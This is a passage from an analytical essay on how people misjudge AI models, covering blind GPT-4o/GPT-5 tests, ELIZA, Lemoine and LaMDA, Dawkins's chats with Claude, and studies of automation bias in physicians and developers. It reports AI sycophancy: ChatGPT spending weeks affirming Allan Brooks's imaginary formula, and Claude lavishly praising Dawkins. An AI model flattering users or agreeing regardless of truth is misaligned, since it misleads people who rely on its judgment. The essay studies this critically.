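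So the result is compatible with a tie or a modest lead for GPT-4o. The same percentages from about 1,430 independent conversations would have been just enough to rule out a tie.

### What the blind tests can say about the protest

An even split could mean that the evaluators were indifferent, or that some strongly preferred one model and about as many strongly preferred the other. Their comments point partly to the second explanation. One evaluator described GPT-4o as a friend who had sensed her emotional state, and found GPT-5 useful but unable to pick up on the "vulnerability and yearning" in her message. Another, who had asked about a lack of success in dating, much preferred GPT-5's suggestion to ask trusted friends for feedback to GPT-4o's assurance of being "worthy of love".

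Evaluators marked GPT-4o as at least somewhat sycophantic in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. They also found more than half of each model's responses robotic, though GPT-4o did better. Its style evidently had real advantages for some readers who didn't know which model they were reading. VentureBeat reports that people who used AI for emotional support, creative work or casual conversation often still chose GPT-4o on the voting site, although this too is based on what visitors chose to post.

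Brand loyalty alone therefore doesn't explain why a user picks GPT-4o in a blind comparison. She may like its warmth or find its advice better, and her vote doesn't show which.

The two tests count against the protesters' strongest claim, that GPT-5 was obviously worse for everyone. If GPT-4o had been much better at personal conversation for most people, 850 conversations would have been more than enough to detect it. But most of the evaluators had not protested. Campaigners had months of shared history with GPT-4o, and some had named it. The test did not reproduce that history, because both models started each conversation afresh. A more informative test would have been to recruit #Keep4o supporters, ask them to predict how often each model would succeed at a set of their own tasks, and then have them judge the answers blind.

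Neither test measures general ability. Surge AI deliberately left out science, mathematics and advanced reasoning, and nobody can check whether a reply to a request for sympathy is correct. The voting site covered some technical problems, but it recorded which answer people liked, even if that answer was wrong. Both tests used a version of GPT-5 that does not reason at length before replying. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5 was well ahead of GPT-4o in mathematics, programming and factual accuracy, and some of the gain in accuracy came from its reasoning mode. A user who asked both models for proofs or programs could have judged them very differently from one who asked for comfort.

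### Complaints that may have been accurate

Some users who thought GPT-5 was worse may have been right about their own tasks. One Reddit user quoted by VentureBeat used ChatGPT to invent fictional worlds, untangle plots and overcome writer's block. The user accepted that GPT-5 was much better for research and programming but found GPT-4o much better for creative work. Someone whose judgment was distorted by affection for a model would be less likely to distinguish between tasks in this way.

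OpenAI partly accepted the complaint. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as "creative ideation", and that their feedback had led to stronger support for this in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This does not prove that GPT-5 was worse at inventing stories, since companies sometimes indulge customers who are mistaken. But attachment seems unlikely to explain all of these complaints, because OpenAI went on to work on the problem they described.

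Familiarity with an old model can also cause a real decline in results when users switch to a new one. Lai describes users who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and writing prompts to suit them. Suppose a novelist's prompts produced a usable scene seven times out of ten with GPT-4o and five with GPT-5. She would be right that the new model worked less well for her, even if prompts written for GPT-5 would have produced eight. But she would be wrong to conclude that GPT-5 was less capable at writing fiction, and she could make that mistake without any fondness for GPT-4o.

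Some complaints may also have been accurate because of how OpenAI introduced GPT-5. ChatGPT now chose automatically which model answered a query, and some users suspected that it was sending their questions to cheaper and weaker models than the ones they used to pick themselves. If they were right, they had received worse answers and blamed GPT-5 as a whole. Altman responded by promising that ChatGPT would display which model had answered.

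Creative quality is also largely a matter of taste, so there may be no measured ability to compare these users' opinions with. For most of the protesters' claims about GPT-5, nobody can say whether the claims were wrong, or by how much.

### Allan Brooks and the formula

Another ChatGPT user's error is much easier to identify. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, came to believe that he had discovered, with ChatGPT's help, a new kind of mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reports that he had no history of mental illness and that the conversations lasted 300 hours over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day.

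Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after about three weeks, helped by answers from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, that contradicted it. Fortune (2025) reports that he was shaken and felt deeply betrayed by the technology.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later obtained the chats and ran automatic classifiers on them that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT. Futurism reports that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic April update by May, so that update cannot explain these results. The model that the company described as more balanced could evidently still agree with a user for weeks.

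The length of the conversation probably made things worse. Amanda Askell, who works on the behavior of Anthropic's Claude models, said that in long conversations chatbots can struggle to recognize that they have become absurd (Longreads, 2025). Each reply builds on everything before it, and by the second week that included hundreds of messages that treated the formula as real. Gemini had none of this history when Brooks consulted it. A new conversation with ChatGPT might also have produced a more sceptical answer, so the episode doesn't show that Gemini was better at mathematics.

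Brooks clearly overestimated ChatGPT's reliability on this subject, but it is much less clear that attachment was the reason. His sense of betrayal suggests a bond, though anyone misled by a trusted source for three weeks might feel the same. ChatGPT's constant agreement is enough to explain much of what happened. Platformer also reports that a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat thought Brooks appeared to be having a manic episode with psychotic features. If he was, his case is a poor guide to how ordinary users who are fond of a chatbot misjudge it.

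Brooks was not foolish to think an AI could help with new mathematics. By April 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI systems had in some cases formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with very little human help. They have since proved major theorems. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Brooks's error was to trust a conversation in which the only evidence that the formula worked was ChatGPT's repeated statements that it did. As a recruiter, he could not be expected to check a proof himself, but he could have asked for one that a mathematician or a proof-checking program could examine.

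## Experts who judged a model by talking to it

Allan Brooks was a recruiter with no training in mathematics or AI, but three well-known cases suggest that people who know more can't be relied on to judge better. In the 1960s, people confided in ELIZA although they knew it was a program. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, or able to feel. In 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that Anthropic's Claude appeared to be conscious.

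Someone impressed by a conversation with a machine may conclude that it performs well, that it understands what it says, or that it is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. These claims are very different. For example, chess programs play superbly, but hardly anyone thinks they are conscious.

Only judgments about a model's performance can be compared with a measured ability. Understanding is partly testable, because a researcher can check whether a model uses an idea correctly in unfamiliar cases, but many people mean something more by the word. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so the calibration gap in beliefs about it can't be measured.

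### How ELIZA turned a sentence into a question

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes it as the first text-producing program designed to converse with people. Users typed a statement on a typewriter connected to a computer, and ELIZA typed a reply.

The program looked for keywords and applied rules attached to them. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) gives the example "It seems that you hate me". One rule for the word "you" has the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. The pattern splits the sentence into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The second part of the rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), replaces the 3 with the third piece to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works just as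 well with "outrank" in place of "hate", because it doesn't depend on the verb's meaning.

ELIZA could also seem to remember earlier parts of a conversation. When a message contained no keyword, the program printed either an empty remark or, under certain conditions, a stored reply it had made from an earlier sentence. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman says early on that her boyfriend made her come to the session. Much later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA printed a question about whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. A therapist who made that connection would seem perceptive.

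The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, a role Weizenbaum chose because patients accept a therapist who seems to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum points out that the speaker supplies this assumption and then credits the other party with background knowledge and insight. People now call this the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read understanding into a program's words.

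### What ELIZA's users got wrong

Weizenbaum wrote in the 1966 paper that once a program's rules are explained, its "magic crumbles away" and people think they could have written it themselves. But in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Others were outraged to learn that he could read their conversations.

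These people certainly confided in the program, but it is much less clear that they misjudged it. The secretary wanted privacy from Weizenbaum, which was reasonable since he was her employer, and people confide in diaries without thinking that the paper understands them. Her beliefs about ELIZA's abilities are unknown. She could have checked what the program could do by reading its rules or typing in nonsense.

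The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues, who had written a program similar to ELIZA, suggested in 1966 that a computer system might treat several hundred patients an hour if the method proved beneficial. Weizenbaum wrote in his book that a number of practicing psychiatrists believed ELIZA itself could grow into almost fully automatic therapy, which appalled him. There is no sign that these psychiatrists were fond of the program. They knew what therapists do and may have thought that much of it consisted of prompting patients to talk. It would take a clinical trial, not a persuasive transcript, to show whether that is enough to help a patient.

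In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argues that neither people nor machines understand anything absolutely, and that how much understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation. By that standard, ELIZA might have understood enough to keep a user talking, but not nearly enough to advise her about her boyfriend.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine's job was to test LaMDA, the system he may have misjudged. He worked in Google's Responsible AI group and was assigned to find out whether LaMDA showed prejudice, for example against certain religions, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022). He knew LaMDA was a recently built computer program, and told the reporter Nitasha Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, that he would otherwise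 have taken it for a child of seven or eight.

Lemoine's evidence was what LaMDA said. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* recounts that he transcribed nine conversations and submitted them to Google with an argument that the model was sentient. In one of them, the chatbot described itself as a person and discussed its rights. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) is an interview that he and a collaborator joined together from several sessions, editing some of their own prompts for readability but none of the replies.

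The prompts in Lemoine's interview with LaMDA mattered at least as much as the replies. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. Its reply was an enthusiastic yes. A model trained to continue conversations plausibly would probably agree whether or not it felt anything.

An obvious check was to have someone else question LaMDA. When Tiku asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself a dialogue agent. Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the answer it thought she wanted. He may well have been right, but then LaMDA may also have given him the answers he wanted, because he had treated it like a person.

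Lemoine was more careful in his internal memo than his later reputation suggests, writing that Google could not yet say definitively whether LaMDA was sentient. He also called it "possibly the most intelligent man-made artifact ever created", a claim about performance that is much easier to test. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had tested a version of LaMDA on school-level mathematics problems that year. Even when prompted to reason step by step, it solved about 14%, compared with 57% for PaLM, a larger Google model. Mathematics is only one kind of intelligence, and LaMDA was built for conversation, but someone who had only talked to it would not have known how weak it was at mathematics.

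Google said that Lemoine was mistaken and put him on paid leave after he went public, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022). It later fired him. He seems to have been fond of LaMDA, and he asked colleagues to take good care of it in his absence. But he told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not a scientist, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. His fondness may have led to his belief or followed from it, or his religious views may have contributed to both.

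### Dawkins's conversations with Claude

*If a machine can make jokes and write poetry* (Dawkins, 2026) first appeared on UnHerd on 30 April. It describes conversations over nearly two days in which Claude wrote sonnets about the Forth Bridge in several styles, discussed whether it had an inner life, and commented on a novel Dawkins was writing. He named the chatbot Claudia and felt that he had gained a friend. When he doubted that it was conscious, he did not say so, to avoid hurting its feelings.

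One exchange, which a later version of the essay leaves out, sounds more like the chatbot being attached to Dawkins. He told Claude that restless legs had got him up in the night, and it replied "I am glad". When he asked why, Claude said it was glad he had come back. Dawkins took this as a sign that Claude valued his friendship, then remembered that it doesn't run between messages and so couldn't have missed him. He still called the remark the most human thing Claude had said.

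Dawkins hedged his conclusion. He asked what more it could take to convince a doubter that such machines are conscious, but also allowed that Claude might be an intermediate stage on the way to consciousness. When Peter Hoskin asked if he still believed it in *Dawkins's leap of faith*, an interview from November 2026, Dawkins said "I don't know" and that he had "perhaps foolishly" stuck his neck out.

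### The unpublished novel

Dawkins found Claude's understanding of his novel "so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that he told Claude it was conscious, whether or not it knew. The essay quotes none of Claude's comments on the book, so readers can't tell whether Claude noticed something a careful human reader would have missed or mostly praised the book.

An author is in some ways the ideal judge of how well a model reads his book, because he knows which clues he planted and what a scene is supposed to mean. He is also the person most likely to find praise of the book intelligent. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues hadn't shown the chatbot a novel, but one short conversation with a flattering chatbot still raised their trust in its competence.

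The replies that Dawkins does quote contain plenty of praise. Claude called one of his jokes "absolutely delightful" and said a question about time was "possibly the most precisely formulated question anyone has ever asked" about its existence. This doesn't prove that praise changed his opinion. He may have been right about the comments on the novel, since leading models in 2026 could summarize and analyze long texts well. But he had no check to separate his pleasure from his assessment, though one would have been easy to set up. He could have uploaded the novel to two new chats, saying in one that he had written it and in the other that he was looking for reasons to reject it. Any comments on the plot and characters that appeared in both chats would have had little to do with his being the author. He could also have mixed these notes with some from human readers and ranked them all blind.

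Claude's answer about time could also be checked against how language models work. Dawkins had asked whether it read the first word of the novel before the last. Claude said that it read the whole book at once, and compared its grasp of time to the way a map contains space. Dawkins found the thought so striking that he wondered how an unconscious being could have produced it, but the answer is half right at best. Language models can process many words of a text in parallel, but they write their replies one fragment at a time, each depending on those before it. So Claude wrote its answer, which denied any before and after, in a definite order.

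### "At least as competent as any evolved organism"

Dawkins wrote that talking to several Claudes and ChatGPTs had convinced him that they were "at least as competent as any evolved organism". That includes humans, so the claim is very large, and he needs to specify which tasks he means. Claude is better than nearly everyone at writing a passable sonnet in a few seconds, but conversation offers no evidence about whether it can build a dam, which is Dawkins's own example of animal competence.

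*When Claudia met Claudius* (Dawkins, 2026), his follow-up five days later, includes some better tests, though he didn't intend them as tests. He has two Claude conversations write letters to each other and explains their allusions in footnotes. The second chat, Claudius, had tried to work out why Dawkins's hearing aid had stopped working. None of its suggestions helped, and a human specialist solved the problem instantly. According to Claudius's letter, the fault was a blocked wax guard. The comparison is a bit unfair to Claude, since the specialist could pick up the hearing aid and look at it.

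Both chats also kept wishing him good night in the morning. Even without access to a clock, a chatbot can avoid this error by not guessing the time.

Dawkins counts it as a success that Claudius instantly cleared up a puzzle about the carbon cycle that had long bothered him. According to the letter, he had noticed that a cycle with "vast permanent reservoirs" isn't really a cycle, and that the name covers two processes on different timescales. The point about timescales is sound, since Earth scientists distinguish a fast cycle through living things from a slow one through rock. But a geochemist could quickly have told him that the reservoirs are not permanent, because volcanoes return carbon from rock to the air over many millions of years. If the letter is a fair summary of the conversation, Claudius presented a common confusion as an insight and credited Dawkins with it.

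Dawkins was fond of the chatbots but still noticed several of their failures. He complained that they answered a playful question with an encyclopedia entry, and coined the word "encyclopediarrhoea" for the habit. His fondness may have affected his judgment of errors he couldn't see for himself, or how he weighed the hearing aid against the sonnets, but the essays don't contain enough evidence to tell.

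### A test for flattery

Dawkins knew that language models tend to flatter, and he tested for it. He asked one new chat whether Donald Trump was the worst president in American history and another whether he was the best. Both replies listed opinions on each side without taking a side. The test was well designed and gives some evidence that Claude did not simply agree with whatever a new user's question implied.

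He then told his two long-running chats about the result. Claudia wrote that it was "embarrassed" by the others and that the two questions did not deserve equally cautious answers. Dawkins and the chatbots treated this as frankness brought out by conversation, but sycophancy would produce the same reply. His conversation with Claudia already included a joke that having Trump as one's user was worse than having a complete idiot, which was a good clue to what he would like to hear. To tell frankness from flattery, he would have needed an admirer of Trump to spend three days with another Claude and then ask it the same question.

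One of the letters discusses an automated reminder about long conversations and drifting calibration, which apparently reflected a similar concern. Claudia's letter concedes that a drifting model would also report feeling sure of its answers. In a footnote, Dawkins says he isn't sure what the reminder was about and suggests it was "perhaps the mothership getting bossy."

### What the critics and defenders disagree about

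Most critics accepted that Claude performs well. Jerry Coyne, also an evolutionary biologist and a friend of Dawkins, asked the chatbot Grok for a sonnet mocking people who think sex is a spectrum. In *Dawkins* (2026), published by Why Evolution Is True, he called the result excellent and far better than he could do himself. He may have been a generous judge, since the poem argued for his own opinion, and one commenter complained that it contained little figurative language. Coyne did not conclude that Grok was conscious, but he repeated as fact Claude's claim that all its thinking is simultaneous.

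The neuroscientist Anil Seth, writing in The Nerve, also thinks Dawkins was right to be impressed by what language models can do, but objects to his inferring that they are conscious. Seth argues that people are quick to see a mind behind fluent language, while few are tempted to call AlphaFold conscious, although that protein-structure model is built in much the same way. Gary Marcus, in *Richard Dawkins and The Claude Delusion*, adds that Dawkins should have asked how Claude produces its words. A model that has learned from human writing will write about feelings because people do. Both critics accuse Dawkins of the argument from personal incredulity, which he had taught his readers to distrust. They say he concluded that Claude was conscious because he couldn't imagine how an unconscious machine could say such things.

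The objection is easier to assess as a matter of probability. By Bayes' rule,

odds of consciousness after the chat = odds before × P(these words if conscious) / P(these words if not)

The Skeptic's *Richard Dawkins and AI* (2026) argues that a model can be expected to produce such words whether or not it experiences anything. If so, the fraction is close to 1, and two days of conversation should barely change a person's opinion. In an earlier conversation that Dawkins published, ChatGPT said there was no inner emotional reality behind its words, according to Mathew Ingram's *Has Richard Dawkins lost his mind or has AI gained one?*. The reasoning that rules out Claude's musings as evidence about consciousness also rules out this denial.

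The fraction is far from 1 for performance, because a weak model is much less likely than a strong one to write a good sonnet. Talking to a model is a reasonable first step in judging its ability, but it isn't enough for a final judgment.

Some critics go further and deny that models understand anything. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026), says that Dawkins looked for support for his idea when he should have tried to break the illusion. Novella asked ChatGPT whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away to wash his car. It recommended walking. When he reworded the question slightly, it pointed out that the car had to get there too.

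Novella's advice about testing is good, and he is right that Dawkins's deep philosophical questions were easy for a model trained on the work of philosophers. But the car wash example involves a different chatbot, and people also fall for trick questions. Novella also says that future models may become impossible to catch out and still not be thinking. If so, his conclusion never rested on the car wash example. He calls language models fragile, "like all narrow AIs", which is hard to reconcile with the major theorems they proved later that year. Someone who is sure that a model has no mind can underrate its abilities, just as someone who thinks of it as a friend can overrate them.

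The statistician Olle Häggström, in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, thinks that most of the mockery was unfair. He agrees with Marcus that Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text, is about intelligence, not consciousness. But he notes that we can't observe other people's consciousness either. To the usual reply that other people have brains like ours, Häggström answers that brains are living tissue, material objects and computing devices, and nobody knows which of these matters. He therefore finds Marcus's certainty less justified than Dawkins's doubt. Seth does give a reason to lean towards Marcus's view, which is that a brain is more than a computer and a simulated hurricane doesn't blow off real roofs. But the two sides disagree about whether simulated consciousness would be unreal in the same way.

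Some people who mocked Dawkins said he had "AI psychosis" or had become infatuated. Neither would prove him wrong, but infatuation would affect how far others should rely on his impression. Readers can assess an argument he makes without considering his feelings. But if his evidence is two days of private conversation, they have to rely on his judgment, which infatuation might have swayed.

A more likely explanation than attachment is that Dawkins already had a theory that allowed for conscious computers before he talked to Claude. Hoskin points out that Dawkins had speculated in *The Selfish Gene*, fifty years earlier, that consciousness might arise when a brain's model of the world includes a model of itself, and that computers might reach that point. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues found that a relationship-seeking model raised belief in AI consciousness, which is much better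 evidence than Dawkins's case that such a model can change people's minds.

### Why famous cases give no error rate

Lemoine is close to a clear counterexample to the idea that experts are immune. He knew that LaMDA was a program, and testing it was his job, yet he relied on answers that his own questions had invited. Dawkins's expertise was in evolution, not in how language models produce text. Understanding the mechanism also helps less now than it did in 1966, when Weizenbaum could point to the rule that produced each reply. An engineer who knows how a language model was trained usually can't say why it wrote a particular sentence.

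These cases don't show how often experts go wrong. Many people at Google must have talked to LaMDA without declaring it sentient, but newspapers didn't interview them, and Dawkins attracted attention because he was already famous. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to pick the experts before knowing what they would conclude, and give them questions with known answers. Medicine and programming would suit such a study much better than consciousness, where nobody could mark the answers.

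## Doctors and programmers: misjudging a tool without attachment

Medicine and programming are good fields for testing whether professionals misjudge a model they aren't attached to, because researchers can check a diagnosis against the right answer and time a programmer's work. None of the studies measured attachment, but it was probably weak, since most of the doctors used the tool for only one session and the programmers used a code editor, which isn't designed to encourage attachment.

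### Flawed advice for trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources.

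Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into those for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician describes the errors as clinically significant.

Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

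These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

However, the trial had no group working without the model, so some of the 14-point difference may come from the second group missing out on good advice rather than from the errors. An earlier trial, published in 2024 and described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, suggests that the missed advice accounts for little of the difference. Among its 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians in Pakistan may have gained more from good advice,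 though, because they had trained to use it.

It is also a little harsh to say the physicians misjudged GPT-4o. A physician who expected it to be right nine times out of ten might have been correct about the real model but wrong about the altered version, which had errors in half of the cases. The trial shows that training and professional knowledge did not reliably protect physicians from bad advice, but not how accurate they believed the model was.

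### How a suggestion replaces a search

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, long before language models. Suppose a doctor is reading about a patient with chest pain when software suggests heartburn, before she has formed her own view. That suggestion becomes an anchor, a starting point from which people tend to adjust too little. She now has an answer that fits, so she doesn't order a heart tracing. When she reads that the pain spreads to the left arm, she attributes it to a strained muscle.

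Each step makes the next more likely, because someone who has stopped looking for evidence has less of it to weigh against the suggestion. *Black Box Warning* quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information". Accepting a wrong suggestion is called a commission error, and missing a problem because the software didn't flag it is called an omission error.

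There is good evidence that people defer more to a tool when they see its answer before forming their own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the tool was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Experienced primary care physicians mostly resisted wrong advice, but even they deferred more when they saw the tool's answer first.

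With numerical judgments, researchers can measure how far advice pulls people:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that a person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, the software estimates 60%, and she settles on 50%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Using a related regression method, they found that the AI's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

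That much influence can be rational, since averaging two independent estimates often reduces the error. The experts became more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after bad advice. Some of those reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but didn't make the reversals more frequent. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

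*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

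The supposed product only gave a category for each image. It did not chat, flatter or express concern, and the radiologists had only just started using it, so attachment seems unlikely to have affected their judgment.

### Physicians who also ignored good advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% before the advice to 82.6% after it.

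The table sorts the 736 decisions by who was right at first. The published counts are enough to work out every cell.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 (physician gave up the right answer in 17) |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 (physician switched to the right answer in 110) | 44 |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. They also failed to take CORA's correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they needed it, so they lost more right answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better if they had always accepted its answer.

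Chanda's physicians deferred somewhat too much in one kind of case and too little in another, so a single label such as "overtrust" would describe them badly.

Citations seemed to affect whether physicians kept their own right answers when CORA was wrong. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of its citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. The physicians also rated the citations themselves, so those whom CORA had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously. Even so, a doctor who changes her answer because a textbook passage seems to contradict it is responding to apparent evidence, which is very different from deferring out of attachment.

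### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, typically a couple of hours long, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

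| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, thought afterwards that they had needed 80, and actually needed 119.

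The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so poor time judgment alone doesn't explain their mistake. The actual times came from the developers' own reports after each task, so they had recorded the numbers that contradicted their impression.

A developer does each task only once, so she can't compare how long it takes with and without AI. She has to base her forecast on past experience and what she has heard about the tools, and she may base her later estimate largely on that forecast. She could also give memorable successes more weight than small losses of time. In screen recordings, developers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and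 one reported losing at least an hour to a problem before solving it without AI.

Developers may have felt faster with AI partly because the work was easier. Some said it took less effort, and an easy two hours can feel shorter than a hard hour and a half. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers were trading speed for ease, but found the evidence unclear. They think overoptimism probably contributed to the slowdown, because developers were free to stop using AI whenever it wasn't helping.

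Attachment is a poor explanation for the gap, because the economists and machine learning experts, who did none of the work, overestimated the benefit by more than the developers did. A shared belief that AI makes programmers faster is enough to explain both errors, though some developers may have held on to that belief because they liked the tool.

The 39-point difference between the felt and measured changes is also not strictly a calibration gap, because working time depends on the developer and the project as well as the model. A model can produce correct code and still slow down a developer who knows the project well enough to write the code herself faster than she can check the model's version.

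### What METR found later

The slowdown occurred with early-2025 tools, among developers with unusually deep knowledge of large, mature projects. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut working time by 18% for the original developers (95% interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), but both intervals include zero effect.

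But the experiment probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI cuts the time for eight of them by 5% and for the other two by 90%. The average saving is 22%, but if the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment will measure 5%.

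METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of the people who disliked working without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR considers it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, found speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context.

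Workers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result.

Seven respondents said in at least two answers that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could examine the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. But nobody timed the respondents, so we can't say how far off the typical estimate is. The tools have improved, so even a median estimate of three times could be closer to the truth than the developers' estimates were in 2025.

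Some developers are reluctant to give up AI because they depend on it to get their work done. Their reluctance sounds a bit like attachment. One told METR, "I really like using AI!" Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The second comment is more revealing, because few people have an emotional bond with Uber. METR's reports also contain no sign that these developers turn to AI for comfort.

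### Good advice and good work marked down

People can also discount advice because a machine produced it, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) tested this with 642 people and 20 moral dilemmas from a *New York Times* advice column. GPT-4 wrote its own answer to each dilemma in the style of the columnist, philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

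One group saw only the dilemmas, and 72.6% preferred to get advice from a human expert. A second group read the human's and the language model's answers, labeled by source, and 53.2% found the human's more useful. A third group read the same answers without labels, and only 46.3% found the human's more useful.

The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is hard to interpret because the groups answered different questions, one about whom to ask and the other about which answer was better. The last comparison is easier to interpret because the texts were identical, and the label alone lowered GPT-4's result by about seven percentage points. But moral advice has no answer key, so this shows a bias against the source, not necessarily an underestimate of its accuracy.

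Some professionals penalize colleagues for using AI. In an experiment described in *Research* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code and rated its author 9% less competent if they believed the author had used AI. Reviewers who had not adopted AI accounted for nearly all of this penalty.

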